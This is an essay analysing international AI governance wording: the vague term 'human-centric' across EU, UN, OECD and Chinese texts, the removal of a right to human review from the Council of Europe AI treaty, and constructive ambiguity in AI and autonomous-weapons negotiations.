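The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no purpose clause. The European Parliament proposed one in June 2023 with human-centric AI as the first aim, but the final text put the internal market ahead of it. In *Tracing the Moving Target*, Deoda and Natani (2026) searched EU documents from 2018 to April 2025 and found that the Parliament increasingly used "human-centric AI" in its resolutions and amendments. "Trustworthy AI", which usually accompanies that label, stayed largely in preparatory papers, and only around 15% to 20% of the documents containing it were legal acts or proposals for them. The first recital of the 2026 regulation that postponed the Act's oversight duties repeats the aim of promoting human-centric AI.

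The preamble to UN General Assembly resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), describes such systems as "human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive", among other terms that the resolution does not explain. The same paragraph ends with "keeping the human person at the centre". Neither phrase appears in the numbered paragraphs, which contain the Assembly's requests to governments. But those paragraphs repeatedly call for "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems, so they include "human-centric" indirectly, as part of what the preamble says that term means.

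Paragraph 5 of the resolution deals with bad purposes much more directly. It calls on all member states and, where applicable, others to stop using AI systems that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law". The request isn't binding, but it specifies who should act, what they should do and how to tell which systems it covers, and a government could apply it without deciding what "human-centric" means.

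The Council of Europe's drafters left "human-centric" out of their treaty. In the explanatory report they present dignity and autonomy as part of "human-centric regulation and governance", so the adjective describes what governments do rather than companies' products. *Regulating AI from Europe* (2025) contrasts the AI Act, which aims to improve the internal market through rules for human-centric AI, with the treaty, which it calls a "thematic fundamental rights treaty". The treaty has less need of the label because it protects rights directly.

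### How the OECD moved the phrase

The OECD has used both "human-centric" and "human-centred" since 2019, but not always in the same places.

| Part of the document | 2019 | Current text |
|---|---|---|
| Background note | "human-centric approach" | "human-centred approach" |
| Preamble | "human-centric approach" | "human-centric approach" |
| Heading of Principle 1.2 | "Human-centred values and fairness" | "Respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values", with fairness and privacy |
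| Clause 1.2(a) | Neither word | "democratic and human-centred values" |

The change in the background note probably means nothing, since the OECD left the other spelling in the preamble and gave no sign of intending a distinction. The change to the heading is more interesting. The OECD's 2019 text listed the rule of law, human rights and democratic values under the heading on human-centred values. In 2024 the OECD put them in the heading itself, explaining only that it had expanded some headings "for clarity". The G20's principles still have the old heading.

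The OECD kept the phrase but moved "human-centred" into the clause, which had never contained it. AI actors now "should respect" human-centred values throughout a system's life. The phrase is now part of a statement of who should do what, which is the closest it comes to a duty in any of these texts.

A duty to respect "human-centred values" would still be hard to breach. The clause lists examples such as dignity, privacy and labour rights, without separating the human-centred ones from the democratic ones. A company that respected everything on the list would have nothing obvious left to do. The old heading at least summarised the clause. Now that "human-centred values" is a separate item within the clause, it could be read as a further category, which the OECD hasn't described.

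### One Chinese phrase and several English ones

China's 2023 Initiative opens its proposals with a "people-centered approach". The Chinese text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs uses the phrase *yi ren wei ben* (以人为本), roughly "taking people as the foundation". The UN General Assembly's official Chinese text of resolution 78/265 uses the same phrase for both "human-centric" and "keeping the human person at the centre". The Initiative's English wording alone therefore doesn't show that China meant to offer an alternative to Europe's "human-centric".

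Chinese state media translate the principle in other ways. Xinhua's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution* (2024) uses "human-centered", and China Daily (2024) uses "people-oriented". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs was still using "people-centered approach" in July 2025. A difference between the English adjectives used by Brussels and Beijing may therefore reflect only a translator's preference, rather than a disagreement.

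The English text of the UN resolution describes trustworthy systems as ones that "are such that they are" human-centric. The Chinese text uses *bixu* ("must"), so it reads as a requirement.

According to *The EU needs a clear pitch for its human-centric approach*, a commentary from the European development policy think tank ECDPM, EU officials avoid "people-centred" because they associate it with China's emphasis on collective social and economic development over individual civil and political rights. The commentary traces the difference to two Chinese nouns. *Ren* can mean a human, a person or people, while *renmin* means the people as a body of citizens, as in "People's Republic". In 2021 Foreign Minister Wang Yi used *ren* for the theme of a UN forum on sustainable development and *renmin* for the principles of China's development initiative.

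By that test, the AI Initiative's phrase is individual, or at least neutral, because it contains *ren*. The rest of the sentence emphasizes the collective. In Chinese, the goal is the *common* wellbeing of humanity, but the official English omits "common". The approach also presupposes "ensuring social security", meaning the safety of society rather than pensions, and respecting "the rights and interests of humanity". A person can't easily go to court over a right that belongs to humanity. But the Initiative also covers individuals, since it asks governments to protect personal privacy.

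"People-centred" has a separate history in UN development work. The United Nations' *WSIS+20 Zero Draft* recalls that the General Assembly described the Sustainable Development Goals as people-centred in 2015. The UN's standard phrase for its digital aims is a "people-centred, inclusive and development-oriented information society". The *WSIS+20 Review* from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, uses this phrase for the two decades of work that member states reviewed in December 2025. The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), a resolution China introduced, uses both terms in one paragraph of its preamble, calling AI systems "human-centric" and the information society "people-centred".

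Some Europeans give the two words the opposite meanings. CONCORD, the European confederation of development charities, prefers "people-centred" in *Demystifying the people centred approach for the digital transformation* (2024) because the term reflects "the value of each individual person". It sees "human" as the term disconnected from individuals.

### Rights or welfare?

The underlying disagreement is whether to judge success by individual rights or collective welfare. Individual rights give each person a claim that other people's gains don't automatically cancel, while under a collective welfare standard a government succeeds when people as a whole are better off.

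Suppose a national health service wants to train a cancer-screening model on all patients' records without asking them, and expects the model to save 500 lives a year. Under a welfare standard, that benefit is almost enough to justify the plan. A rights standard also requires the service to show that it needs the records and has limited the intrusion on each patient, and a single patient who objects can force it to do so. The service may still be allowed to use the records, but perhaps only after removing names or letting people opt out.

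The rights standard can also overlook people who have no access to a technology. A village clinic with no internet connection will never use the screening model, so the model can't invade the villagers' privacy or discriminate against them. Someone concerned mainly with welfare would see that the villagers are missing the benefits of screening. This helps to explain why "people-centred" suits development texts, which are largely about access.

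European texts address well-being as well as rights. The OECD's first principle concerns inclusive growth and well-being, and recital 6 of the AI Act says AI's ultimate aim should be to increase human well-being. ECDPM's commentary urges the EU to make this explicit and to argue that development and human rights needn't conflict. Otherwise, it warns, partner countries may see "human-centric" as an empty slogan, or as an attempt to set Western civil liberties against China's support for social and economic rights.

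### Which humans, at the centre of what?

DataEthics.eu's *The EU Human-Centric Approach to AI*, by Carolina Aguerre and Gry Hasselbalch, finds that AI frameworks around the world name the human-centric approach as their foundation, although nobody has done the groundwork to define it. The finding is awkward for the EU, which funded the work behind the paper through the European Commission's Service for Foreign Policy Instruments.

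Aguerre and Hasselbalch give "human-centric" several meanings. In law, they identify the approach with the EU's risk-based AI regulation. As a definition this is circular, because the regulation's purpose is to promote human-centric AI. In ethics, the approach covers all seven of the expert group's requirements, including human agency and oversight. They also describe a direction for AI in which human welfare and flourishing come before a system's economic success. Only this last meaning would be a problem for the supermarket, and the AI Act contains no rule requiring that priority.

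The engineering history of "human-centric" may also have narrowed its meaning. Human-centred design is a method for making systems useful and easy to use by studying the people who will use them. It works well for a cash machine, but a method that starts with the user can easily overlook everyone else, and policymakers borrowed the idea without adapting it much. A navigation app that sends drivers down a quiet street to save four minutes serves its users but also affects residents who don't use it. Individual rights may not fill this gap, because each resident's loss is small and the damage is to the street as a whole. A community-centred approach would give residents a say before the designers decided what the app should optimise.

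"Human-centric" also doesn't specify which people should be at the centre. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist and leading advocate of human-centred AI, has called for a "Second Copernican Revolution" that would put people at the centre instead of algorithms. But in one sense people are already there, because they build AI to get things they want. The supermarket's directors are as human as its cashiers, so the word could count against the directors only if some human values were more human than others.

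That would require a theory of human nature, and people have never agreed on one. The philosopher Michel Foucault went further and argued that "man", as the central object of knowledge, was a fairly recent invention that might one day disappear. Even if he was wrong, people who think their own values are the truly human ones have often used that belief to justify ruling or excluding others, and a global standard written mainly by rich countries could repeat the mistake on a smaller scale.

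### What could give the phrase content

A defender of the phrase can reply that it was never meant to impose a duty. Purpose clauses guide the reading of other clauses, and the EU's Court of Justice regularly interprets legislation in light of its aims. Suppose a bank gives its loan officer 72 seconds per case and argues that this still allows effective oversight under Article 14. A court could cite the aim of promoting human-centric AI as a reason to reject that argument.

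This is a fair reply, but it doesn't achieve much in practice. The bank could quote the same sentence of Article 1, which also mentions the internal market and innovation. The applicant's lawyer would do better with the words about a "high level of protection" for fundamental rights, because the EU's Charter lists those rights and courts have applied them for years. A purpose clause also can't supply a rule that the legislators didn't write, so if no other article forbids the supermarket's rota, Article 1 doesn't forbid it either.

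The better reply is that human rights law can define "human-centric". Governments don't need a theory of human nature if they have already agreed on a list of rights, and the OECD and the General Assembly both use the phrase alongside references to human rights. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights recognises rights to just and favourable conditions of work and to social security, so a critic could at least ask whether a state that allows such supermarket rotas is respecting those rights. But the critic could make that argument from the covenant alone, without the word "human-centric".

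The list also varies by country. China has ratified the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights but has only signed the one on civil and political rights. The United States has done the reverse. Each could define "human-centric" by the covenant it has ratified, and they would disagree about both the supermarket's rota and the patient who objects to sharing medical records.

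## How did human oversight drop out of the Council of Europe's AI treaty?

Early drafts of the Council of Europe's AI treaty included a right to have a person review an AI decision. That would have given someone who wanted to challenge a decision a more definite promise than "human-centric" AI. The adopted treaty has no such right, and "human oversight" appears only in the explanatory report.

In a hypothetical case, a city's housing office uses an AI system to decide which tenants to evict for unpaid rent. One tenant believes the system has confused her account with a neighbour's and wants a person to look at the file. *Is There a Human Oversight Requirement in the AI Framework Convention?* (Amoroso, 2025) traces the idea that would have helped her, human oversight, through seven texts.

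| Date | Text | Wording on human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Feasibility study | "sufficient human control and oversight" |
| December 2021 | Paper on possible elements of a treaty | "a mandatory right to human review" |
| June 2022 | Zero draft, Article 7 | A "right to human review", and the option of dealing with a human |
| January 2023 | Revised zero draft, Article 20 | Similar provisions, as "additional procedural safeguards" |
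| July 2023 | Working draft, Article 14 | No human review, but still "the option of interacting with a human" |
| December 2023 | Draft after the second reading, Article 15 | "Recognising the importance of human review / [oversight]" |
| March 2024 | Final text, Article 15 | None |

### Draft by draft

The 2020 study by CAHAI, a preparatory committee, listed human control and oversight among the principles that matter for human rights but that existing law did not explicitly guarantee. A year later, the committee recommended that, as a minimum in the public sector, people should have a right to human review of decisions that an AI system had taken or informed, and public authorities should have to organise adequate review. *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Ævarsdóttir, 2024), a report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, notes an exception where legitimate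 competing grounds were stronger.

A second committee, the CAI, negotiated the treaty itself. The zero draft that its chair proposed in June 2022 would have given people two rights. The first was a right to human review of decisions that AI systems had taken or substantially informed, wherever those systems could affect "human rights and fundamental freedoms, legal rights and interests". This wording was broad enough to cover an eviction and probably also a refused parking permit. The second was a right to know that they were dealing with an AI system, with the option, "where appropriate", of dealing with a human in addition or instead.

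The tenant would have wanted both to talk to a person and to have a human review the decision. She could have explained to a person that the debt was her neighbour's, but that person might have had no power to stop the eviction. A human reviewer would have looked at the decision itself, though perhaps without ever speaking to her.

The revised zero draft of January 2023 kept both rights. The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which the chair and the secretariat prepared that July, dropped human review but kept the option of dealing with a human. Its Article 14 would have given people affected by an AI decision "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights", without specifying who or what would provide them.

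An asterisk beside the heading of Article 14 marks it as the chair's proposal, which the committee had not yet discussed. The right to human review therefore first disappeared before the committee had agreed to remove it. The chair may well have been responding to objections at the first reading, but the published draft doesn't record any. The change was part of a larger redesign. The zero drafts had defined a category of "AI subjects" and given them concrete rights. The July draft dropped the category and most of those rights, and concentrated on what states must do.

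The December draft, published by the Council of Europe (2023) after the second reading, restored human review in a weaker form. Article 15 began by "recognising the importance" of human review and then required effective guarantees. That recognition created no obligation, but the tenant's lawyer could have used it to argue that a guarantee without human review wasn't "effective".

Negotiators use square brackets for wording they haven't settled. Amoroso describes the whole reference as bracketed, but in the published draft the brackets enclose only the word "oversight". The negotiators therefore seem to have been closer to agreeing on human review than on human oversight, although every provision was still subject to reservations. The draft no longer included the option of dealing with a human.

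The same draft had three options for the last paragraph of the preamble. Options A and B would have promoted AI that was, among other things, lawful, ethical, accountable and transparent. Only option C, which had appeared with identical wording in July, mentioned people's role. It listed "human agency and oversight", "technical robustness and safety" and "privacy and data governance", the names of the first three requirements in the EU expert group's 2019 guidelines. Neither its reference to human agency and oversight nor the reference to human review in Article 15 remained after the final reading.

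The adopted Article 15 requires each party to ensure effective guarantees, safeguards and rights where an AI system "significantly impacts upon the enjoyment of human rights". The right had narrowed, and so had the condition for applying it. In 2022 it was enough that a system could affect somebody's legal interests, whereas the adopted text requires a significant impact on human rights. An eviction would almost certainly meet that test and a refused parking permit probably would not, but each government decides for itself, according to the Council of Europe's explanatory report.

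### Who objected, and who wanted it out?

The objections to removing human review are public. On 13 March 2024, the day before the committee's final session ended, the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights called for the treaty to protect explicitly "the right to human review of automated decisions". She treated this as part of the right to an effective remedy, which Article 13 of the European Convention on Human Rights already guarantees.

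The Parliamentary Assembly, whose members come from national parliaments, made the same request after the text was final. In Opinion 303, adopted unanimously on 18 April 2024, it asked governments to add a reference to "human review" to Article 15. Ævarsdóttir, the Assembly's rapporteur, pointed out that earlier public drafts had contained such a reference, that the preparatory committee had wanted a mandatory right, and that the draft explanatory report already mentioned human oversight. Ævarsdóttir thought the reference all the more important because Article 15 applied only to significant impacts, and added that nobody should take this threshold to mean that human review is unnecessary below it.

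This was a modest request. Ævarsdóttir did not propose an amendment on whether the treaty should bind companies, because it was unrealistic to expect governments to reopen that compromise. But she evidently thought they might accept two words on human review. The Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty without those words on 17 May 2024.

Much less is known about who wanted the words removed. Only potential parties to the treaty could attend the drafting group's sessions. Ævarsdóttir, who followed the negotiations for the Assembly, could attend only the plenary meetings, and reports that some of the last compromises, particularly on the treaty's scope, reached the plenary too late for meaningful debate.

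Amoroso calls the closed drafting a departure from the Council of Europe's usual practice. That may be true of excluding observers, but keeping governments' positions confidential was not unusual. In the 1960s the organisation rejected a proposal to publish the preparatory papers of its conventions and chose to publish explanatory reports instead, on the understanding that they would not reveal what each delegation had argued.

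The usual explanation is that the United States objected. Amoroso writes that the US "reportedly opposed any binding language on human involvement in AI decision-making", citing a 2024 article by Luca Bertuzzi on the news site Euractiv. Ævarsdóttir quotes a letter to the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, urging the US to seek an exception for itself rather than ask other countries "to sacrifice safeguards they are prepared to establish". The letter suggests that campaigners believed the US was weakening the text, but it doesn't show what American negotiators said about human review.

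The reported motive is plausible. Critics whom Amoroso cites saw the weaker wording as a concession to win signatures from countries outside the Council of Europe, such as the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, which would make the treaty look global. All four have since signed. But there is no public record of the negotiations, so American opposition is credibly reported but unconfirmed, and other governments may have been content to let the US take the blame.

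### The oversight that stayed in

The treaty still uses the word "oversight" in Article 8, which requires each party to ensure that "adequate transparency and oversight requirements", tailored to the context and the risks, are in place. This clause changed little between July 2023 and the final text, while the clause on human review disappeared.

Amoroso explains that Article 8 is no substitute for human oversight because it refers to supervision by institutions, through audits, review boards or regulators, while human oversight means that a person reviews, approves or overrules particular outputs. The housing office could satisfy a national rule based on Article 8 by having an auditor test the system every year. Even if the audit found that the system confuses 2% of accounts and the city fixed it, the rule would not require anyone to open the tenant's file before the bailiffs arrived.

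Institutional oversight is still useful because an auditor with a thousand files can see a pattern of errors, while a case officer who sees one wrong account at a time may take each for an isolated mistake. The tenant needs both kinds of oversight, but the treaty's text mentions only the institutional kind, which won't help her this month.

Article 26 adds another kind of oversight by requiring each party to have at least one independent body to oversee compliance with the treaty. The explanatory report distinguishes this specific duty from the general principle in Article 8.

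The commentary on Article 8 mentions human oversight only as an example. Paragraph 65 encourages parties to ensure that AI systems have effective and reliable oversight mechanisms, "including human oversight". The footnote to those words, on the "important link" between human oversight and human agency, also mentions human determination.

The footnote is the only place where the Council of Europe brings the three terms together. The drafters list the OECD's 2019 Recommendation and UNESCO's text among their sources, and both use "determination". Some delegations may have wanted the other terms acknowledged and been able to get only a footnote. It has almost no legal force, because it is a note to a recommendation in a commentary. Amoroso still sees some value in it as evidence, because it connects human oversight to individual autonomy, one of the treaty's basic principles under Article 7.

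### Paragraph 103

The fullest statement on human oversight is in paragraph 103 of the explanatory report, which deals with Article 15. It consists of three sentences.

The first limits what Article 15 does. Parties must ensure that procedural guarantees that already exist under the international and domestic law that applies to them "remain available and effective" when AI is involved. For example, if tenants can already appeal to an official against an eviction, the city can't abolish the appeal by handing the decision to software, but this requirement doesn't create an appeal for tenants who never had one.

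Under the second sentence, where an AI system "substantially informs or takes decisions impacting on human rights", effective guarantees "should, for instance, include human oversight", which covers human review before or after the decision. This trigger is almost the same as a bracketed phrase in the December draft of Article 15, which might also have covered an AI system's "acts". So the negotiators moved both the trigger and the idea of human review from the article to the commentary.

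The third sentence describes good oversight. Where appropriate, the system should have "built-in operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself" and should respond to its human operator. The people responsible for oversight should have the necessary competence, training and authority. This sentence closely follows recital 73 of the EU's AI Act, which the drafters list among the texts they took into account. The commentary therefore contains a short version of the EU's idea of human oversight and adds the individual review that Article 14 of the Act lacks.

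### Does the commentary bind anyone?

Under Article 31 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, lawyers must read a treaty's terms in good faith and give them their ordinary meaning, in context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. The context includes the treaty's own text, any agreement about the treaty that all the parties made when they concluded it, and any related document that some parties drew up at that time and the others accepted.

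Article 32 allows an interpreter to use supplementary material, including preparatory work, to confirm a meaning reached under Article 31. The interpreter can also use it to determine the meaning when Article 31 leaves it ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a plainly absurd or unreasonable result.

A court must consider paragraph 103 from the start if it is part of the treaty's context, but may turn to it only for those two purposes if it is supplementary. There is a respectable case for treating it as context, because government experts prepared the explanatory report and no state seems to have formally dissented from it. Ian Sinclair, a leading authority on the Vienna Convention, gave the Council of Europe's explanatory reports as a prime example of documents that belong to a treaty's context.

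However, the report opens with a disclaimer that it is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, so Amoroso classes it as supplementary. The Council of Europe can give such a report more weight. In 2018 its Committee of Ministers endorsed the explanatory report to a protocol updating the organisation's data protection convention, and that report is expressly part of the context for interpreting the protocol.

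The AI treaty's report can still be useful because Article 15 is hard to apply on its own. The phrase "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights" could mean almost anything from a form letter to a full hearing, and human oversight is the only example the drafters give. Amoroso infers that the drafters regarded oversight as the main safeguard, but doesn't conclude that Article 15 makes it compulsory, because the report uses "should".

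This would be true even if the report were part of the context, because a binding commentary under which guarantees "should, for instance" include human oversight would still leave governments free to choose another guarantee. A city that relied on paragraph 103 alone could offer the tenant a detailed explanation and a second check by different software. It would have to show that these were effective, which might be difficult, but it wouldn't be in breach just because no human took part.

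### A duty from another treaty

Amoroso therefore looks for the duty in human rights law, which mostly limits what states may do but also requires them to protect people. Lawyers call these duties to protect *positive obligations*. For example, if a state lets a factory store explosives beside a school without precautions and they go off, it may have violated the children's right to life even though no official caused the explosion. The European Court of Human Rights has consistently held that states must have effective rules to minimise foreseeable risks to human rights. The doctrine has traditionally covered hazards such as dangerous industry and environmental damage.

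Amoroso extends it to AI in five steps:

1. States must take effective measures against foreseeable risks to human rights.
2. AI systems that take or substantially inform decisions about those rights create such a risk, because they make errors that even their developers can't always predict or explain.
3. A person in the decision process can prevent many of these errors or limit the harm.
4. At present, no technical safeguard can replace that person.
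5. States must therefore require human oversight of such systems.

The third step rests on Amoroso's point that people fail in different ways from machines, because people understand what a decision means. It doesn't require them to be more accurate. People are biased and tired, and some act in bad faith. But a housing officer who sees exactly the same debt against two flats on one landing may suspect a mix-up, while the system may treat them as two good matches.

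This is a good reason to want human oversight, but research on automation bias weakens it. The officer's different way of thinking helps the tenant only if the officer thinks independently, and people who work with a machine's recommendations often stop doing so. Amoroso partly answers this with conditions. Operators must be able to approve or override decisions while the system is in use, and they need training in how it typically fails and in their own field. The interface should give them reasons and make it easy to disagree. Their employer must not punish them for being slow or for overruling the machine, a condition the explanatory report doesn't mention.

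With these conditions, the argument supports a much more demanding duty than having a human in the loop. A state would need to check that oversight was working, and having an officer who had to approve 400 evictions in a day would not satisfy that duty.

Step four, a claim about technology, is the most doubtful. Amoroso limits it to the present but adds that machines are unlikely to replicate human judgement in the foreseeable future. Whether it holds surely depends on the task. A second program that compares account numbers might find the tenant's mix-up faster than any officer, but it would be bad at judging whether to evict a family because the father had gone into hospital and missed two payments.

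There is also a gap between steps four and five, because human rights courts usually let states choose how to protect a right, as long as the protection is adequate. A government could combine strict limits on error rates, automatic checks and a quick appeal, and argue that this protected tenants at least as well as a human reviewer in every case. To rebut this, Amoroso would need to show that no such combination is enough. For the claim about the Court's approach to risk, Amoroso cites a scholarly study of its case law, but no judgment that requires human oversight of an AI system.

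A narrower version of the argument is easier to defend, because existing law guarantees a human decision in some cases. The European Court of Human Rights has held that anyone at risk of losing their home should be able to have an independent tribunal decide whether the eviction is proportionate. For now, that means a human judge. Under paragraph 103, Article 15 requires states to keep such guarantees available and effective when AI is involved. The tenant could therefore demand a hearing without relying on the words the negotiators removed. The hearing would come later than an internal review and might cost her more, but the judge could stop the eviction.

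### Can a deleted right come back?

The drafting history counts against reading a duty of human oversight into the treaty. The negotiators weakened a draft right to human review and then removed it. The Parliamentary Assembly asked for a reference to it, but the ministers adopted the treaty without one. If a court now found the same right in Article 15, it would be granting something that its supporters failed to secure in the negotiations, and a country that signed because the right had been removed could fairly feel cheated. The Vienna Convention also allows a court to consider preparatory work where a text is unclear, and the published drafts are the best evidence of that work available to anyone outside the negotiations.

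This objection defeats the claim that Article 15 by itself requires human review, but the duty Amoroso proposes comes from human rights law in general. Negotiators can't amend the European Convention on Human Rights by deleting a sentence from a draft of another treaty. In the explanatory report, the drafters say they did not intend to create new human rights obligations or undermine existing protections. The AI treaty leaves in place any human oversight that the European Convention already requires in a particular case, but adds no such requirement of its own.

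The deletion is also hard to interpret. Some governments may have rejected any binding rule on human involvement. Others may have thought the right too specific for a framework treaty, or assumed that existing law covered it. But the negotiators kept human oversight as their only example of an effective guarantee, so they most likely agreed that it was valuable and disagreed about making it compulsory.

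A more serious limit on Amoroso's argument is that the European Convention on Human Rights binds only members of the Council of Europe, which excludes the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. Amoroso notes that other human rights bodies also recognise duties to protect people from dangerous activities, but relies mainly on the European Court of Human Rights. EU members will have the AI Act's oversight rules anyway, so the argument would matter most in countries such as the United Kingdom and Switzerland, which are bound by the Convention but are outside the EU.

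### Where the treaty stands

None of this has reached a court, because the treaty is not yet in force. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* page still listed only the EU's ratification. The 21 signatories are the EU, 15 members of the Council of Europe and five countries from outside it. Fewer than half of the 11 non-European states that took part in the negotiations have signed.

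The EU took almost a year to ratify the treaty. The European Commission proposed ratification in June 2025, and the European Parliament approved it on 11 March 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Member states' governments agreed on 21 April in *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (Council of the European Union, 2026), and the EU ratified the treaty in May.

The treaty needs at least four more ratifications to enter into force, including three by members of the Council of Europe. These three will probably have to come from outside the EU, because none of its 27 member states has signed separately, and the European Commission argues in its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)265* (2025) that only the EU has the power to conclude the treaty. The 15 European signatories that could provide them include Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

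Once the treaty is in force, its parties could bring human review back by agreeing on how to interpret it. They will meet in a Conference of the Parties, which can recommend interpretations. These are not legally binding, but parties should take them into account in good faith, as Ævarsdóttir explains. The conference could recommend, for instance, that an "effective" guarantee against wrongful eviction include a person who reads the file. If all the parties agreed to that interpretation, it would carry more weight than paragraph 103, because Article 31 of the Vienna Convention also requires interpreters to consider later agreements between the parties about what a treaty means.

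The EU would have strong influence over such a decision. The Commission wants the EU to have 27 votes in the conference, one for each member state, though the parties must first agree on the voting rules by consensus.

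## Where else did negotiators choose words open to several readings?

Negotiators of the Council of Europe's treaty moved the subject of human review into the commentary, so governments that wanted a binding rule on it and governments that opposed one could both sign. Diplomats call this *constructive ambiguity*, meaning wording that negotiators leave open on purpose so that parties who disagree can all accept it. In a famous example from 1967, the UN Security Council unanimously called for Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied" in that year's war. Israel took this to mean some of the territories, and Arab governments took it to mean all of them.

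In AI texts, open wording takes at least five forms.

| Form | Example | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| An undefined umbrella term | "human-centric" (General Assembly, 2024) | AI must respect each person's rights | AI must benefit people as a whole |
| An action noun with no actor | "robust human oversight" (agenda of the UN dialogue, 2026) | Companies must watch their own systems | A regulator must inspect them |
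| A qualifier | "appropriate to the context" (OECD) | Riskier systems need stricter safeguards | Whoever runs the system decides |
| A string of near-synonyms | "human agency and oversight" (OECD, 2024) | Two protections for different people | One idea, stated twice |
| Silence | No human review in the Council of Europe's treaty | Governments rejected it | Existing law already covers it |

A phrase can be open to several readings without anyone intending it, because drafters run out of time or assume everybody knows what a word means. Successive drafts can show that negotiators changed a word, but rarely show why. Participants can explain why, though they often have an interest in the answer. An analyst who has only the final text can show that a phrase has several readings, but has to infer whether anyone intended them.

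The Council of Europe's drafts show that negotiators removed human review, but the evidence that the United States wanted it removed is second-hand. The OECD published both versions of its clause on "human determination", but every explanation for the change is an inference.

### The General Assembly

In the resolution on AI that the United States introduced in March 2024, the General Assembly encouraged governments to promote human oversight. Its examples were the review of automated decisions, a human alternative to them, and redress for people they harm. These differ so much that a benefits office could cite the paragraph whether it lets claimants deal with a person from the start or pays compensation two years after its software got a claim wrong. The encouragement also applies only "where appropriate" and in line with governments' own priorities and circumstances.

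More than 120 countries co-sponsored the resolution, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote. Such broad agreement would probably have been harder to reach if the paragraph had demanded one particular kind of oversight, but this is an inference from the final text. The Global Digital Compact, which governments adopted that September, also contains the terms "human oversight" and "human-centric" without defining either.

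In the Compact, governments promised two bodies, a scientific panel on AI and the dialogue that first met in Geneva in July 2026. They negotiated the terms for both in 2025, and Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) follows the text from a zero draft through two revisions. The first revision proposed an independent committee to help choose the panel's members, and opened the whole dialogue to companies, researchers and campaigners. The second gave states more power over appointments and limited everyone else to a single plenary segment of the dialogue.

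Global Partners Digital called this a clear regression, but the wording was not ambiguous, since everyone understood what a single segment meant. Negotiators can weaken a text using clear language, so a weaker draft is not in itself evidence of constructive ambiguity.

Two other changes fit the description better. The draft's opening paragraph limited both bodies to non-military uses of AI, which Global Partners Digital feared would exclude many systems with both civilian and military uses. For example, a model that picks out vehicles in satellite photographs can help a city plan its roads or an army plan a strike. The word "non-military" doesn't settle whether the model is covered. The draft also had stronger language on human rights in places, but didn't clearly link it to the UN bodies that examine governments' human rights records. A government could therefore endorse the language without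 expecting those bodies to ask how it had acted on it.

This account comes from a campaigning organisation that wanted a larger role for groups like itself, but its claims are specific enough to check against the drafts. It mentions no dispute over the words "human oversight". The Group of 77 and China rejected the draft for other reasons, mainly that they wanted the new arrangements to put help for developing countries first.

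### China's speeches at the UN

Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło (2026) argue in *Framing AI at the UN*, a policy brief from the University of Lodz in Poland, that the central feature of China's statements on AI at the UN in 2024 and 2025 is "the deliberate use of normative ambiguity".

They collected 794 speeches from the website of China's mission to the UN, all delivered in Chinese by Chinese diplomats. They then used MAXQDA, a text-analysis program, to label passages by seven themes: development, society, economy, governance, AI, security, and "hegemony" or the West. They counted how often each theme appeared and how often two themes appeared in the same passage.

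AI accounted for 322 of the 8,451 labelled passages, or 3.8%. It overlapped with another theme 412 times, and 165 of those overlaps (40%) were with development. Governance came next with 121 and security third with 54, while only seven were with hegemony and the West. (The brief's text and table disagree about the total number of passages on hegemony, but this doesn't affect the figures for AI.)

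These counts are good evidence that Chinese diplomats talk about AI mainly as a means of development. They do not show that the language is ambiguous, because a passage about development gets the same label whether it is vague or exact. The researchers base their claim about ambiguity on their reading of the speeches. They found that terms such as "fairness", "inclusiveness" and "people-centred development" recur with little or no definition, and that the diplomats avoid discussing surveillance, data governance and enforcement. They infer that China uses such terms to attract a broad coalition, especially of developing countries, without committing itself to legal standards.

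The inference is plausible. In a 2024 position paper that Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło quote, China asked for an AI governance framework based on "full respect for national policies and practices". Such a framework could hardly require any government to change its policies. China's mission also took advantage of the word "human-centric" being undefined. It reported that the resolution China had introduced in 2024 called for AI development to "adhere to" human-centredness, although the resolution's preamble uses "human-centric" as an adjective describing AI systems.

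However, the study has no comparison group. Diplomats from most countries speak in generalities at the UN, and the American resolution of March 2024 also allowed for national priorities and left "human-centric" undefined. The researchers would have needed to label American or European speeches in the same way to show that the vagueness was distinctively Chinese. Evidence that it was deliberate would have to come from drafts in which China resisted a definition, or from testimony by someone who was there.

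China's texts are not all vague, as its 2023 clause on human control shows. Strategic ambiguity may explain some of the wording, but this is inferred from finished speeches.

### Weapons that select their own targets

The evidence is much better for the talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. States have held these talks in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a framework treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

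For years the talks on lethal autonomous weapons focused on the phrase "meaningful human control". The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* traces the phrase to a 2013 paper on Britain's approach to unmanned systems. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) credit the British campaign group Article 36 with putting it at the centre of the debate, and describe the phrase as easy to understand and "characterised by constructive ambiguity".

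In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, the legal scholar Crootof (2016) set out three readings of the phrase. One state might insist on a human in the loop for each of a weapon's actions, another might accept a human on the loop, and a third might treat the original programming as enough control. If an army released a drone to hunt for tanks and then lost radio contact, only the third state would clearly be satisfied.

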